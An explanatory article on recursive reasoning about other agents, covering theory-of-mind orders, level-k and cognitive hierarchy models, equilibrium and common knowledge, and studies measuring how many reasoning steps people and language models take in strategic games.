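# Recursive Reasoning About Other Agents in Human-AI Interaction and Planning

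## What it means to reason about another agent's reasoning

Recursive reasoning about other agents means predicting what someone will do by modelling how they think, including what they think about the predictor. Economists study it in games, and psychologists study it in children and animals. AI researchers build it into systems that have to act among people, such as self-driving cars and negotiating programs. These systems need it because people react to what they expect a machine to do. A pedestrian steps off the kerb partly because she believes the approaching car will brake, so the car's software has to account for that belief to predict what she will do.

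### Two cars on a narrow road

*Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) introduces the problem with two cars driving toward each other on a narrow road. Both drivers swerve to avoid a crash, but they pick the same side of the road and crash anyway. Suppose the road runs from west to east. Ella drives east, Walter drives west, and each can pull over to the north or south verge. They get past each other only if they choose different verges. Each scores 1 if they pass and 0 if they do not.

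Ella's best response is the action with the highest expected payoff given what she expects Walter to do. If she thinks he will go north with probability p, then going south earns her p on average and going north earns her 1 − p. She should therefore go south when p is above one half and north when it is below. Neither direction is better in itself, so her choice depends on p, just as Walter's depends on the probability he assigns to her going north.

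A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, in which everyone's choice is a best response to everyone else's. On the narrow road, Ella going south and Walter going north is one equilibrium, and the reverse is another. In a third, each driver tosses a coin. Neither can do better against a partner who tosses a coin, but they crash half the time. Game theorists call such deliberate randomising a mixed strategy, and they disagree about whether people really do it. *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (Aumann and Brandenburger, 1995) instead treats the probabilities as the other player's uncertainty about what a player will do. On that reading, Ella need not toss a coin for Walter to be unsure which way she will go.

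The probability p is a belief about an action. It often rests on a nested belief, which is a belief about another agent's belief. If Ella thinks that Walter expects her to go south, she will predict that he goes north, and so she will go south. This reasoning uses theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, goals and intentions to others and predict what they will do from these. Theory of mind comes in orders, and De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013), in *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?*, give a second-order example in which Alice doesn't know that Bob knows that she is throwing him a surprise party.

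Suppose the north verge is smoother, so a driver who doesn't consider the other driver's choice takes it. Mu and colleagues would call this driver order 0, because an order-0 agent treats its partner as part of the environment. An order-1 driver assumes the other is order 0, expects the other to take the north verge, and goes south. An order-2 driver assumes the other is order 1, expects the other to take the south verge, and goes north. In general, an agent of order k ≥ 1 chooses the best response to an agent of order k − 1.

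The choice flips with each added order of reasoning, so two drivers can crash even when each reasons correctly from what they assumed. Two order-1 drivers crash because both go south, and an order-0 and an order-2 driver crash because both go north. Drivers exactly one order apart always pass, because the higher-order driver predicts the other correctly. An order-0 and an order-3 driver also pass, but only because there are just two verges, which lets the order-3 driver predict the correct one for the wrong reason. Thinking further ahead doesn't help Ella unless she also knows how far ahead Walter thinks.

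Ella can learn about Walter's order of reasoning by watching him drive. In Bayesian updating, she multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the observation under that hypothesis, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose she starts with a 40% probability that Walter is order 0 and will go north, and a 60% probability that he is order 1 and will go south. Her best response is to go north. Then she sees his car edge north, which an order-0 driver would do 80% of the time and an order-1 driver 20% of the time. The products are 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 and 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, so the probability that he is order 0 rises to 0.32 / 0.44, or about 73%. Her best response is now to go south. If he edged north again, the probability would rise to about 91%.

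### The regress and two ways to end it

Walter is also watching. If Ella begins to turn south, he will update his beliefs about her. She should take that into account, and he should take into account that she does. The economist Thomas Schelling described the same difficulty with a couple who lose each other in a department store. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) explains that Robert should go to the second floor only if he expects Liz to go there. She will go only if she expects him to go, so he has to consider what she expects him to do, then what she thinks he expects her to do, and so on, with no natural place to stop.

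One standard solution is to look for a fixed point, a set of expectations that come true if everybody holds them and acts on them. This is an equilibrium, and the usual explanation of how people reach one relies on common knowledge. A fact is mutual knowledge if everyone knows it, and common knowledge if everyone also knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. If the council writes privately to each driver that eastbound traffic takes the south verge, the rule is mutual knowledge, but Ella can't be sure that Walter got his letter. A large sign at the spot where they meet makes it common knowledge. A settled habit can have the same effect. The philosopher David Lewis analysed such habits as conventions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the idea with driving on the right in the United States. Keeping right would put Ella on the south verge and Walter on the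 north.

The difference between the two kinds of knowledge can change what people do, even when a public announcement tells them only what they already know. In a puzzle that goes back to the mathematician J. E. Littlewood, two diners have barbecue sauce on their faces. Each sees the other's face but not her own. The cook announces that at least one person is messy, which both already knew, and keeps ringing a bell until the messy diners have wiped their faces. At the first ring, neither moves. Each then realises that the other would have wiped her face if she had seen a clean one across the table, so her own must be messy. At the second ring, both wipe their faces. Before the announcement, neither could have drawn that conclusion from seeing the other sit still.

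Brandenburger and Aumann found that players need less of this infinite tower for their expectations to form an equilibrium than game theorists had supposed. With two players, it is enough that each knows the payoffs, knows that the other is rational and knows what the other expects. If Walter knows what Ella expects of him, and knows that she responds rationally, he can only expect her to take a verge that is a best response to her expectation. The same is true of Ella's expectation of Walter, so the two expectations form an equilibrium. With three or more players, the result requires more, including common knowledge of what everyone expects. Even the two-player result assumes that the drivers already know each other's expectations. It doesn't explain how two strangers on an unmarked road could come to know them.

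John Harsanyi modeled players with private information by assuming that the private parts of the game come from a probability distribution that is common knowledge. Albrecht and Stone (2018), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, grant that this allows elegant analysis but call it rather impractical for a machine that must deal with unknown agents. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2011), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, add that equilibrium is a limited guide to action because there may be several equilibria with no clear way to choose among them, as on the narrow road, and because an equilibrium doesn't tell a player what to do when the other departs from it. For example, if Walter is visiting from Britain and keeps left, knowing that keeping right is an equilibrium doesn't help Ella.

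The other solution is to stop the recursion at a finite level. In Albrecht and Stone's account, the modeller assumes some simple behaviour at the lowest level, for instance that the other agent picks actions at random. The agent works out the best response to that behaviour, then the best response to that response, and so on until it reaches its own level. Level-k models use this idea. A level-k reasoner models the other as level k − 1, and a level-0 agent doesn't model the other as a reasoner. The method always gives an answer, but its drawback is that every agent assumes it thinks one step further than its partner, which can't be true of both agents.

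A cleverer design cannot remove the limit to a finite number of levels. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi point out that an agent of unbounded optimality would have to model the other agent's model of itself, which creates a self-reference problem much like those behind Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the halting problem. An agent with finite levels may therefore fail to predict a more sophisticated one. In practice, the loss may be modest once an agent has a couple of levels. De Weerd and colleagues had simulated agents play each other in four competitive games, three of them versions of rock–paper–scissors. First-order and second-order agents clearly beat less capable opponents, but third-order reasoning added little. These were zero-sum games between programs, though, and it isn't obvious that the same holds for people or for cooperation.

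### Planning over time: MDPs and POMDPs

So far each driver has made a single choice, but real driving is a series of small ones. Such a series is usually described as a Markov decision process, or MDP, which has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state, and a reward. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Solving an MDP means finding a policy, a rule that gives an action for every state, that maximises the expected sum of rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less. On the road, a state is the position and speed of both cars, and an action is a turn of the wheel. Ella can treat Walter as part of the MDP as long as his way of driving is fixed, because she can average over what he tends to do in each state when she calculates the probabilities of the next state. *A Computable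 Game-Theoretic Framework for Multi-Agent Theory of Mind* (Zhu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) builds the levels this way. Once the others' level-0 strategy is fixed, a level-1 agent has an ordinary MDP to solve, and the solution is then used to define an MDP for the level-2 agent.

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, covers the case in which the agent can't fully see the state. It receives observations that depend on the state, with some probability of error, and keeps a belief, which assigns a probability to every possible state. After each step it predicts how the state has changed and then corrects the prediction by Bayesian updating. A policy now gives an action for every belief. In the textbook example, which Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi also use, there is a tiger behind one of two doors and a prize behind the other. Opening the prize door gives a reward of 10, and opening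 the tiger's door gives −100. Listening gives −1, and the agent hears a growl from the correct side 85% of the time. An agent with one move left should open a door only if it is at least 90% sure where the tiger is, because 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, the same as the reward for listening. Starting from even odds, one growl makes it only 85% sure, but two growls from the same side make it about 97% sure. Ella's problem has the same structure when she doesn't know Walter's level. His level is the hidden state, and the movements of his car are the observations.

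An ordinary POMDP still doesn't explicitly represent what Walter believes about Ella. Interactive POMDPs (I-POMDPs) add this by including models of the other agent, along with its beliefs, in the hidden state.

### How the literature numbers the levels

Researchers start counting levels at different points, so the same number can mean different things in different papers. *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026) treats "higher-order theory of mind" and "depth of mentalising" as synonyms, but depth of mentalising often starts at −1. *Monte Carlo Planning method estimates planning horizons during interactive social exchange* (2015) explains that an agent at −1 acts on an impersonal environment, an agent at 0 asks what type its partner is, and an agent at 1 asks what type its partner thinks it is. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024) use the same scale in *ℵ-IPOMDP*,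 so their depth-0 agent already models someone and corresponds to level 1 on a scale that starts at 0. *EnactToM* (2026), a test of theory of mind in simulated household agents, counts layers of knowledge instead, so knowing a fact is depth 1 but order 0.

| Scale | Lowest agent on the scale | Conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Theory-of-mind order k (Mu and colleagues) | Order 0 ignores the other's choice | Level k |
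| Depth of mentalising k, starting at −1 (Alon and colleagues) | Depth −1 reacts without modelling anyone | Level k + 1 |
| I-POMDP level 0 (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi) | Level 0 treats the other as noise | Acts like level 1 facing a random opponent |
| Nested knowledge of depth d (*EnactToM*) | Depth 1 knows a fact about the world | Roughly level d − 1 |

The I-POMDP row is the most likely to mislead, because a level-0 agent in that framework plans the way a level-1 player does against a random opponent. Like level-0 agents elsewhere, it does not model the other agent as reasoning, but it does plan around the other agent's actions, which it treats as noise. In Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's version of the tiger game, such an agent assumes that each door may open by itself with probability 0.1 per turn, and it works out the best plan under that assumption. Similarly, the zero-order agents of de Weerd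 and colleagues remember how often the opponent has played each move and give the best response to those frequencies, so they too play like level 1 against an opponent with fixed habits.

### What the other will do, wants and believes

People often confuse three questions about another agent: what it will do, what it wants, and what it believes about whoever is asking. Answering one does not necessarily answer the others.

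Ella might predict Walter's action without knowing anything about his mind. If she has met him on this road fifty times and he went north on forty-five of them, she can go south expecting him to go north, and she will usually be right. But her forecast depends on how she behaved on those occasions. If he went north because she always went south, the forecast may fail when she does something different.

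Albrecht and Stone treat recognizing an agent's goals and plans as a separate task from predicting its actions, and note that a plan often allows more than one next step. On the narrow road, Ella already knows that Walter wants to get past, just as she does, but she can't infer from this which verge he will take. If he is delivering a parcel to a house on the north side, however, his goal determines his action, and his beliefs about her hardly matter. Most of the plan-recognition methods that Albrecht and Stone survey also assume that the observed agent doesn't know it is being modelled, so they don't cover the case where Walter drives differently because Ella is watching.

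Ella's reasoning becomes recursive when she considers what Walter believes about her. The statisticians Joseph Kadane and Patrick Larkey, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) quotes, held that in a game played once, only a player's opinion about the opponent's behaviour matters, because everything else she thinks about him can be averaged into that opinion. For a single choice this is right, because Ella's best response depends only on p, and beliefs about beliefs only help her estimate p better. The argument weakens once the game has more than one move. If Ella edges south early, she changes what Walter expects of her, and so what he does next. She can't work out how much that early move would help her from a single forecast of his behaviour made beforehand.

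## Level-k and cognitive hierarchy models

Economists developed level-k models in the 1990s to explain why people playing a game for the first time often don't play its equilibrium. The modeller specifies level 0 as a probability for each action, and a player at each higher level plays the best response to the level just below. To predict how a group will play, the modeller also needs the share of people at each level. Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson published an early version in 1994, and Rosemarie Nagel applied the idea a year later to a number-guessing game that economists still use to illustrate it.

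### Guess two thirds of the average

Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, asked the members of a group to pick a number from 0 to 100 at the same time. Whoever came closest to two thirds of the group's average won a prize. In the only equilibrium, everybody picks 0. Two thirds of the average can't be more than 66.7, so nobody has a reason to guess higher than that. If everybody sees this, nobody has a reason to guess above 44.4, and so on down to 0.

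Level-k reasoning starts instead from the average level-0 guess, which is 50 if level-0 players pick at random. A level-1 player then guesses 33.3, a level-2 player 22.2, a level-3 player 14.8 and a level-4 player 9.9. In general, a level-k player guesses 50 × (2/3)^k, which approaches 0 without reaching it. These figures ignore a player's own effect on the average. In a group of 16, the exact best response when the others average 50 is 32.6, but Nagel saw no sign that anyone tried to work this out.

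Nagel ran four sessions of this version with a total of 67 people. In each session, 15 to 18 people sat far apart in a classroom and played four rounds. The winner of each round got 20 Deutschmarks (about $13) and the others got nothing. In the first round, the average guess was 36.7 and nobody picked 0. Almost half the guesses were close to 33.3 or 22.2, and at most a tenth were at level 3 or deeper. Two thirds of the average was about 25, so the level-2 players were close to the best possible guess, and a player who had worked out the equilibrium and picked 0 would have lost.

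Nagel also varied the multiplier. With one half instead of two thirds, the average fell to 27.1, and nearly 30% of the guesses were near 12.5, the level-2 guess. With four thirds, the average rose to 60.1. Elimination rules out no numbers in that version, yet the median guess was 66, almost exactly four thirds of 50. This is good evidence that people start from 50 and reason forwards, rather than starting from 100 and crossing numbers out.

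### Responding to a mixture of levels

A level-3 player in this model believes that everyone else is at level 2, which is a strange thing to believe about a room full of people. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, let each player expect a mixture of all the lower levels instead. They assume that the levels in the population follow a Poisson distribution, so the share of people at level k is

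f(k) = e^(−τ) τ^k / k!

where τ is the mean level. Under this formula the ratio of level k to level k − 1 is τ/k, which shrinks as k grows. Camerer and colleagues chose it because each further step puts more strain on working memory, so fewer people should take it. A level-k player knows the relative sizes of the groups below, but overlooks everyone at level k or higher. The player therefore expects level h, for any h below k, with probability f(h) / (f(0) + … + f(k − 1)).

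With a mean level of 1.5, about 22.3% of people are at level 0 and 33.5% at level 1. A level-2 player assumes everyone else is in one of these two groups, and so expects 40% to be at level 0 and 60% at level 1. The player therefore expects an average guess of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40, and guesses two thirds of that, or 26.7.

| Level | Share of people (τ = 1.5) | Guess in the level-k model | Guess in the cognitive hierarchy model |
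|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 50 on average | 50 on average |
| 1 | 33% | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 25% | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 13% | 14.8 | 23.9 |
| 4 | 5% | 9.9 | 22.8 |

The two models differ most for deep thinkers. A level-10 player in the level-k model guesses 0.9 and loses. In the cognitive hierarchy model, deeper thinkers have more accurate beliefs about the other players, so the guesses level off at about 22.3, which is the winning number if the population really has a mean level of 1.5.

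The mixture also helps explain games where beginners play surprisingly close to equilibrium. Suppose many firms decide at once whether to enter a market. Entering pays 1 if there is room for everyone who enters and 0 if there isn't, and staying out pays 0.5. If there is room for 30% of the firms, a level-1 player expects half of them to enter at random, so it stays out. A level-2 player believes that 40% of the others are at level 0 and the rest at level 1, so it expects only 20% to enter and enters itself. If there is room for 70%, the level-1 player enters, while the level-2 player expects 80% to enter and stays out. Higher levels act as though they moved later and could correct the mistakes of lower levels, so total entry follows the room available fairly well, as it does in experiments. In the plain level-k model, players switch between entering and staying out with each added level,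 like the drivers on the narrow road.

Camerer and colleagues use a game that requires no calculation, taken from an experiment by Miguel Costa-Gomes, Vincent Crawford and Bruno Broseta. One player picks a row and the other picks a column. Each cell shows the row player's payoff first, then the column player's.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 45, 66 | 82, 31 |
| Upper middle | 22, 14 | 57, 55 |
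| Lower middle | 30, 42 | 28, 37 |
| Bottom | 15, 60 | 61, 88 |

Top gives the row player the highest payoff whatever the column player does, and 92% of row players chose it. The best response to Top is Left, but 36% of column players chose Right. A level-1 column player expects the row player to choose at random, in which case Right has an average payoff of 52.75 and Left only 45.5. A column player needs a second step of reasoning to consider the row player's payoffs, expect Top and choose Left. The cognitive hierarchy model predicts that 45% of column players will choose Right, which is too high but much closer than the equilibrium prediction of zero.

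### Errors that depend on their cost

People also make mistakes, but they make fewer when a mistake would reduce their payoff more. Quantal response models this by making the probability of each action a proportional to e^(λu(a)), where u(a) is the action's expected payoff and λ measures how sensitive the player is to payoffs. At λ = 0 the player chooses at random, and as λ grows the player approaches a best response. Suppose Ella thinks there is a 60% chance that Walter will go north, so that going south earns her 0.6 on average and going north 0.4. With λ = 5, she goes south 73% of the time. If she thought there was a 90% chance that he would go north, she would go south 98% of the time.

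In *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013) tested which of these ingredients matter for prediction. They pooled ten experiments with 142 two-player games and 13,863 choices, fitted each model on nine tenths of the games, and scored it by the probability it assigned to people's choices in the remaining tenth. Equilibrium predicted poorly. In 82% of the games, at least one person chose an action that has probability zero in every equilibrium, so Wright and Leyton-Brown had to add some random choice to the equilibrium model before they could score it, and the best fit was more than half random.

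Modeling limited steps of reasoning improved results on some data sets, as did modeling errors that become less likely the more they reduce a player's payoff. A model with both usually did best. Of the published models, Stahl and Wilson's from 1994 performed best. It has five parameters, players at levels 1 and 2 respond noisily, and level-2 players can be wrong about how noisy level 1 is. Wright and Leyton-Brown then found that a Poisson cognitive hierarchy with quantal responses in place of perfect ones did slightly better with only two parameters. They recommend it as the default, with a mean level of 1.12 and λ = 0.20 when payoffs are in US cents. A related model with seven parameters scored higher, but its results varied more from one test to the next.

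The gains are smaller than they look. The test data were about 10^110 times more likely under the recommended model than under random guessing, and about 10^90 times more likely under the cognitive hierarchy model without noise. With roughly 1,400 choices in a test set, the two models gave each choice, on average, only about 20% and 16% more probability than random guessing did. Even the better models leave much individual behaviour unexplained. Researchers now fit the same family of models to language models' choices, as in *CHBench* (2025).

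### How many steps people take

Camerer and colleagues estimated the mean level in 24 sets of guessing-game data, with a median estimate of 1.3 and an average of 1.6. Estimates varied widely between groups. They were 1.0 for a group of chief executives, 1.1 for both a group of 80-year-olds and Nagel's students, 1.6 for American high-school students, 2.8 for portfolio managers and 3.7 for game theorists. In five sets of other games, 60 separate estimates had a median of 1.55, and the middle half lay between about 1 and 2.2. Camerer and colleagues suggested 1.5 as an all-purpose guess. *General Social Agents* (2025) still uses 1.5 to generate benchmark predictions for 1,500 games, but lists the need to fix the value in advance as the model's key limitation.

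For the same Poisson model without noise, Wright and Leyton-Brown estimate a much lower mean level from their pooled data, almost certainly between 0.70 and 0.76, which would put nearly half of all players at level 0. The difference partly reflects how the model handles mistakes. Without a noise term, only level-0 players can choose anything other than a best response, so mistakes by higher-level players inflate the estimated share at level 0. With quantal response added, the estimated mean rises to 1.12 and the share at level 0 falls to 33%. A mean level estimated under one model therefore can't be used in another without refitting.

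Experience changes what people choose more clearly than it changes how many steps of reasoning they take. In Nagel's two-thirds sessions, the median guess started between 28 and 35 and had fallen to between 3 and 10 by the fourth round. Guesses could fall without deeper reasoning because players had seen the previous average and could start from it instead of from 50. When depth is measured from the previous average, two steps remained the most common depth in every round. Nagel concluded that people mostly learn by a simpler rule, in which those who aimed too high relative to the last average aim lower next time and those who aimed too low aim higher. About 73% of the adjustments fit this rule. Reasoning did deepen somewhat, as the share of guesses at three steps or more rose from 19% in the second round to 33% in the fourth.

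Higher stakes seem to raise players' level of reasoning. In a version of the game whose equilibrium is 72, Camerer and colleagues estimated a mean level of 4.9 when players could win $4 per round and 2.0 when they could win $1. However, only 14 people played for the higher stakes, and the confidence intervals overlap. Asking people to state what they expect others to do sometimes raises the level too, which suggests that many players can reason a step further but don't bother until prompted.

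### What level 0 does

All these estimates depend on the choice of level 0. A guess of 22 counts as level 2 if level 0 averages 50, as level 1 if level 0 averages 33, and as level 0 if the player just likes the number 22. If modellers pick whichever starting point fits the observed choices, the levels explain nothing. Most studies avoid this by assuming that level 0 chooses uniformly at random, but that is hard to believe in games where one action is obviously terrible for everyone. Other studies choose a starting point by hand for each game, such as bidding one's true value in an auction or picking the leftmost box in a game of hide and seek.

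Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Models of Level-0 Behavior for Predicting Human Behavior in Games*, address the circularity problem with a general rule that uses only the payoffs. Their level-0 player favors actions with the best possible outcome, the best worst case, the fairest outcome, or the best result if both players did the same thing. None of these criteria requires a belief about what the other player is trying to achieve. The weights on the criteria were fitted on one set of games and tested on others, and fairness received by far the largest. The rule clearly improved the predictions of all three models they tried. It also narrowed the differences between the models, so much of the earlier difference may have come from how they compensated for a poor level 0.

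However, this rule makes it hard to tell who is reasoning about the other player. In the matrix game above, Right offers the column player the highest possible payoff (88), the better worst case (31 against 14) and the most equal outcome (57 and 55). Someone who picks it counts as level 1 if level 0 is random, but could just as well be a level-0 player following Wright and Leyton-Brown's rule. Their median estimate of the share of people at level 0 also depends on how level 0 is defined. It is 37% with either random play or the four-criterion rule, but 65% with a more detailed version that also accounts for the size of the payoffs.

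A second reply is to measure level 0 directly. Marina Agranov, Andrew Caplin and Chloe Tergiman paid people to name a number quickly in the guessing game and then revise it, and found that the early choices looked close to random. Konrad Burchardi and Stefan Penczynski put players in teams of two and let each send their teammate one message arguing for a number. They classified the arguments by level and found that level-0 play was clearly different from random. Higher-level players also imagined level-0 behaviour that was very similar to what level-0 players proposed. This is encouraging for the theory because it means people have a fair idea of how an unreflective person plays, although economists haven't agreed on how to model it.

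Shaun Hargreaves Heap, David Rojo Arjona and Robert Sugden raise an objection that no payoff-based rule can overcome. They studied games in which all actions are equivalent in payoffs and differ only in their labels. In the narrow road game, both verges have the same payoffs, so a level-0 driver following Wright and Leyton-Brown's rule chooses at random, and drivers at level 1 and above have no reason to prefer either verge. To predict which verge they choose, a modeller has to know that the north verge is smoother, which the payoffs don't show. Hargreaves Heap and colleagues compared a coordination game, a game in which players try not to match, and hide and seek. Their data ruled out a model with the same level-0 action and the same distribution of levels in all three. Wright and Leyton-Brown reply that the distribution of levels might have differed between the games. That would allow a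 common level 0, but it would mean giving up the idea that levels are stable.

In practice, a modeller needs evidence about level 0 from the specific setting. This evidence is easier to get for a familiar activity with plenty of recorded behaviour, such as driving, than for a new game. Researchers are still working on general rules for level 0. *ElementaryNet* (2025), for example, is a neural network, non-strategic by design, for predicting human play.

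### Whether people have a stable level

If a person's level is a fixed trait, someone who reasons two steps ahead in one game should do so in the next. Wright and Leyton-Brown cite several experiments in which people's apparent levels were surprisingly stable across games, and they add that the game could also reasonably affect how far ahead people think.

Players' average level varies from game to game. Camerer and colleagues' best estimate is 0.73 for the market entry game and 1.73 for the games of Costa-Gomes, Crawford and Broseta. They also analyzed a price-setting experiment by Ernst Fehr and Jean-Robert Tyran, in which groups of four chose prices in two versions of a game. The best-fitting mean level is 0.6 for the version where players gain by matching the others' prices, and 2.6 for the version where they gain by pricing high when the others price low. Players lose more by misjudging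 the others in the second version, so people may think harder when they have more to lose. *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (2024) reports similar evidence from 93,460 decisions in matrix games, where models whose parameters could change from game to game predicted better than models with one fixed set. The more flexible models also let the amount of noise vary, so the improvement doesn't show that the level alone was changing.

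The best defense of the models is that a rough average level is still useful. Camerer and colleagues estimated the mean level on four of their five data sets and used it to forecast the fifth. The forecasts were only a little worse than those fitted to the data directly. They calculated that a player best-responding to such a forecast would have captured between 17% and 71% of the extra money available to someone who knew exactly how the others would play, depending on the data set. Relying on equilibrium would have captured at most 39%, and lost money in one case. These results support a fairly stable average across a population, but a system dealing with one particular person needs an estimate of that person's level in the situation at hand, and the population average is only a starting point for it.

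### Limited ability or a low opinion of others

The same level can reflect limited reasoning ability or low expectations of the other players, so it does not measure ability alone. A person who guesses 33 may be unable to think a second step ahead, or may be able to but doubt that the others will think even one.

The two-player version of the guessing game helps separate limited reasoning ability from low expectations of the opponent. With two players, the lower number is always closer to two thirds of the average, so 0 can't lose to any other number. Even a low opinion of the opponent doesn't justify picking anything else. Camerer and colleagues tested 24 students at Pasadena City College and 24 at the California Institute of Technology. The Pasadena students averaged 54.2, which is no better than guessing at random. The Caltech students averaged 21.7, and their most common choice was 0.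 Many people, including some at a very selective university, therefore miss a step that would help them against any opponent. Camerer and colleagues also cite a study that found a modest correlation between working memory and success at elimination reasoning, which again suggests that ability matters.

Players' choices also depend on how well they expect others to reason. When 136 game theorists played the usual version of the guessing game, their average guess was 19.1. They presumably knew the equilibrium, so those who guessed well above 0 must have expected others to do the same. The most common guess was still 0, but two thirds of the average was about 13, so many of them overestimated their colleagues' reasoning. In the matrix game, the column players who chose Right had either not looked at the row player's payoffs or had looked and doubted that the row player would spot the best row.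 Any such doubt was misplaced, since 92% of row players chose that row.

Wright and Leyton-Brown's estimates contain a similar hint. In the best fit of Stahl and Wilson's model, level-2 players treat level-1 players as much less sensitive to payoffs than they are, with λ at 0.05 instead of 0.16. Level-2 players may be underestimating other people, or they may be sensibly allowing for some level-0 players among them. Wright and Leyton-Brown's later models, which explicitly include such a mixture, suggest that this allowance is at least part of the explanation.

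The cause of a player's low level makes little difference when predicting a single round against familiar opponents, but it becomes important when the opponents change. Someone who guesses 33 because they doubt the others' reasoning will guess lower on hearing that the others are game theorists, while someone who can't see the second step will probably guess 33 again.

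## How deeply language models reason, and what people expect of them

Researchers estimate a language model's level much as they estimate a person's, by having it play games and finding the levels that best explain its choices. *CHBench* covers GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen-max and DeepSeek-V3. These six models played each other in 15 two-player games, four classic and the rest randomly generated, for 30 rounds each. The researchers fitted a level-k model, in which level-0 players choose randomly and higher-level players make occasional errors, by finding the mixture of levels and the error rates that made the recorded choices most probable.

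The average levels ranged from 0.66 for DeepSeek-V3 to 1.13 for Llama. Under a cognitive hierarchy model, the same choices gave a range from 0.44 for Qwen-max to 1.25 for GPT-4o, and Llama fell from first place to third. Giving the models a record of earlier rounds raised the average level of all six. Letting each model first discuss the game with another copy of itself lowered the level of every model except DeepSeek-V3. The effect of the record may have little to do with depth of reasoning, because a model can respond to its opponent's past moves without reasoning about the opponent.

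### When different levels choose the same action

A choice reveals a level only if the other levels would choose differently. In the prisoner's dilemma, one of the games in *CHBench*, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would be better off cooperating. Every level from 1 upwards defects, so defection can't distinguish level 1 from level 3. The fitting procedure has to treat cooperation as random play or a mistake, which makes a model with a trained tendency to cooperate look like a shallow reasoner. Such tendencies seem common. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), a review of fifteen comparisons between models and people, found that the models were mostly fairer, more cooperative or closer to equilibrium than people.

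*Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) gives another example of different levels of reasoning that lead to the same choice. Two players each name the items they want from a pile of goods, and neither gets anything if their combined claims exceed what is there. If level 0 claims a certain bundle, level 1 claims everything else. Level 2 then claims whatever level 1 leaves, which is the level-0 bundle again. The order-0 and order-2 drivers on the narrow road, who both go north, are indistinguishable for the same reason.

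The guessing game does separate the levels, but economists have written about it for thirty years, and a model may have learned the usual answers of 33, 22 and 0 from its training data. It could then give the level-2 answer without taking two steps. *CHBench* argues that classic games have no answer to memorise because each is a type of game rather than one particular set of payoffs. This is unconvincing for the prisoner's dilemma, where the textbook advice to defect holds for any payoffs. Zhang and Sarkar also cite a study in which models did far worse when researchers replaced well-known games with randomly generated ones.

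### Games designed to tell levels apart

In August 2026, Zhang and Sarkar proposed a condition that games should meet if they are used to measure depth of reasoning. A game is level-K distinguishable if each level of reasoning from 0 to K leads to a different action. A game with a finite number of actions can measure depth only up to a limit, because some level must eventually lead to the same action as an earlier one.

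Their new game, Ring 11–20, puts five players in a circle. Each picks a whole number from 1 to 20 and receives that many points, plus 10 for being exactly 3 below the left neighbour and 3 for being exactly 7 above the right neighbour. Level 0 ignores the neighbours and picks 20. A level-1 player expects 20 on both sides and does best with 17, which earns 27 points. Level 2 picks 14 and level 3 picks 11. At level 4, subtracting 3 again would give 8 and earn only 8 + 10 = 18 points, so the player picks 18, which is 7 above the right neighbour's 11, and earns 18 + 3 = 21. A model that just keeps subtracting 3 therefore gets level 4 wrong. From level 0, the full sequence is 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16, 13, and level 10 returns to 20.

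Zhang and Sarkar also adapted three known games to meet the condition. One is the 11–20 money request game, where players gain by asking for slightly less than their opponent. The others are an auction in which the losers also pay and a game in which two players demand shares of a fixed sum. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen 3.6 27B, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek v4 Pro against opponents at levels 0 to 9, so the correct replies were at levels 1 to 10. Either the prompt described the opponent's level, or the model had to infer it from 30 of the opponent's past moves. The table gives the share of actions that were exactly correct, and its last column uses the least noisy histories.

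| Game | Level stated, Sonnet 4.6 | Level stated, other three models | Level inferred, all four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11–20 (modified) | 49% | 89–91% | 81–91% |
| Ring 11–20 | 41% | 71–87% | 55–66% |
| All-pay auction | 54% | 88–93% | 10–18% |
| Demand game | 49% | 84–88% | under 3% |

When the prompt stated the level, three of the models usually chose correctly, at depths well beyond the four or so steps that experiments have found in people. Sonnet 4.6 mostly missed by one step, and its answers were within one level of correct in at least 91% of trials in every game. Its individual best responses were correct, but beyond level 4 it took one too few. Beyond level 4, the prompts also switch from describing how the opponent thinks to giving the opponent's level as a number, so Sonnet may just have been counting from a different starting point, as researchers often do.

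The last column is more relevant to dealing with people, because they don't announce their level. Accuracy depended heavily on the game and fell when histories were noisier. Against level-0 opponents, where a single best response is enough, the models often reasoned several steps too far, even when they had correctly identified the opponent in their written reasoning.

The models did better in trials where their written reasoning mentioned what the opponent expected them to do. For Sonnet 4.6, accuracy was 40% in those trials and 19% in the rest. This doesn't show that the extra reasoning improved accuracy, because Sonnet produced it in only 6% of trials, the fewest of the four models, yet had slightly the highest overall accuracy, at about 21%. Newer models are now available, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, both mentioned in a November 2026 Anthropic announcement, and OpenAI's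 GPT-6.2 Astra, which the research group Epoch AI tested that month. The figures may therefore understate what current models can do.

### The same model against different opponents

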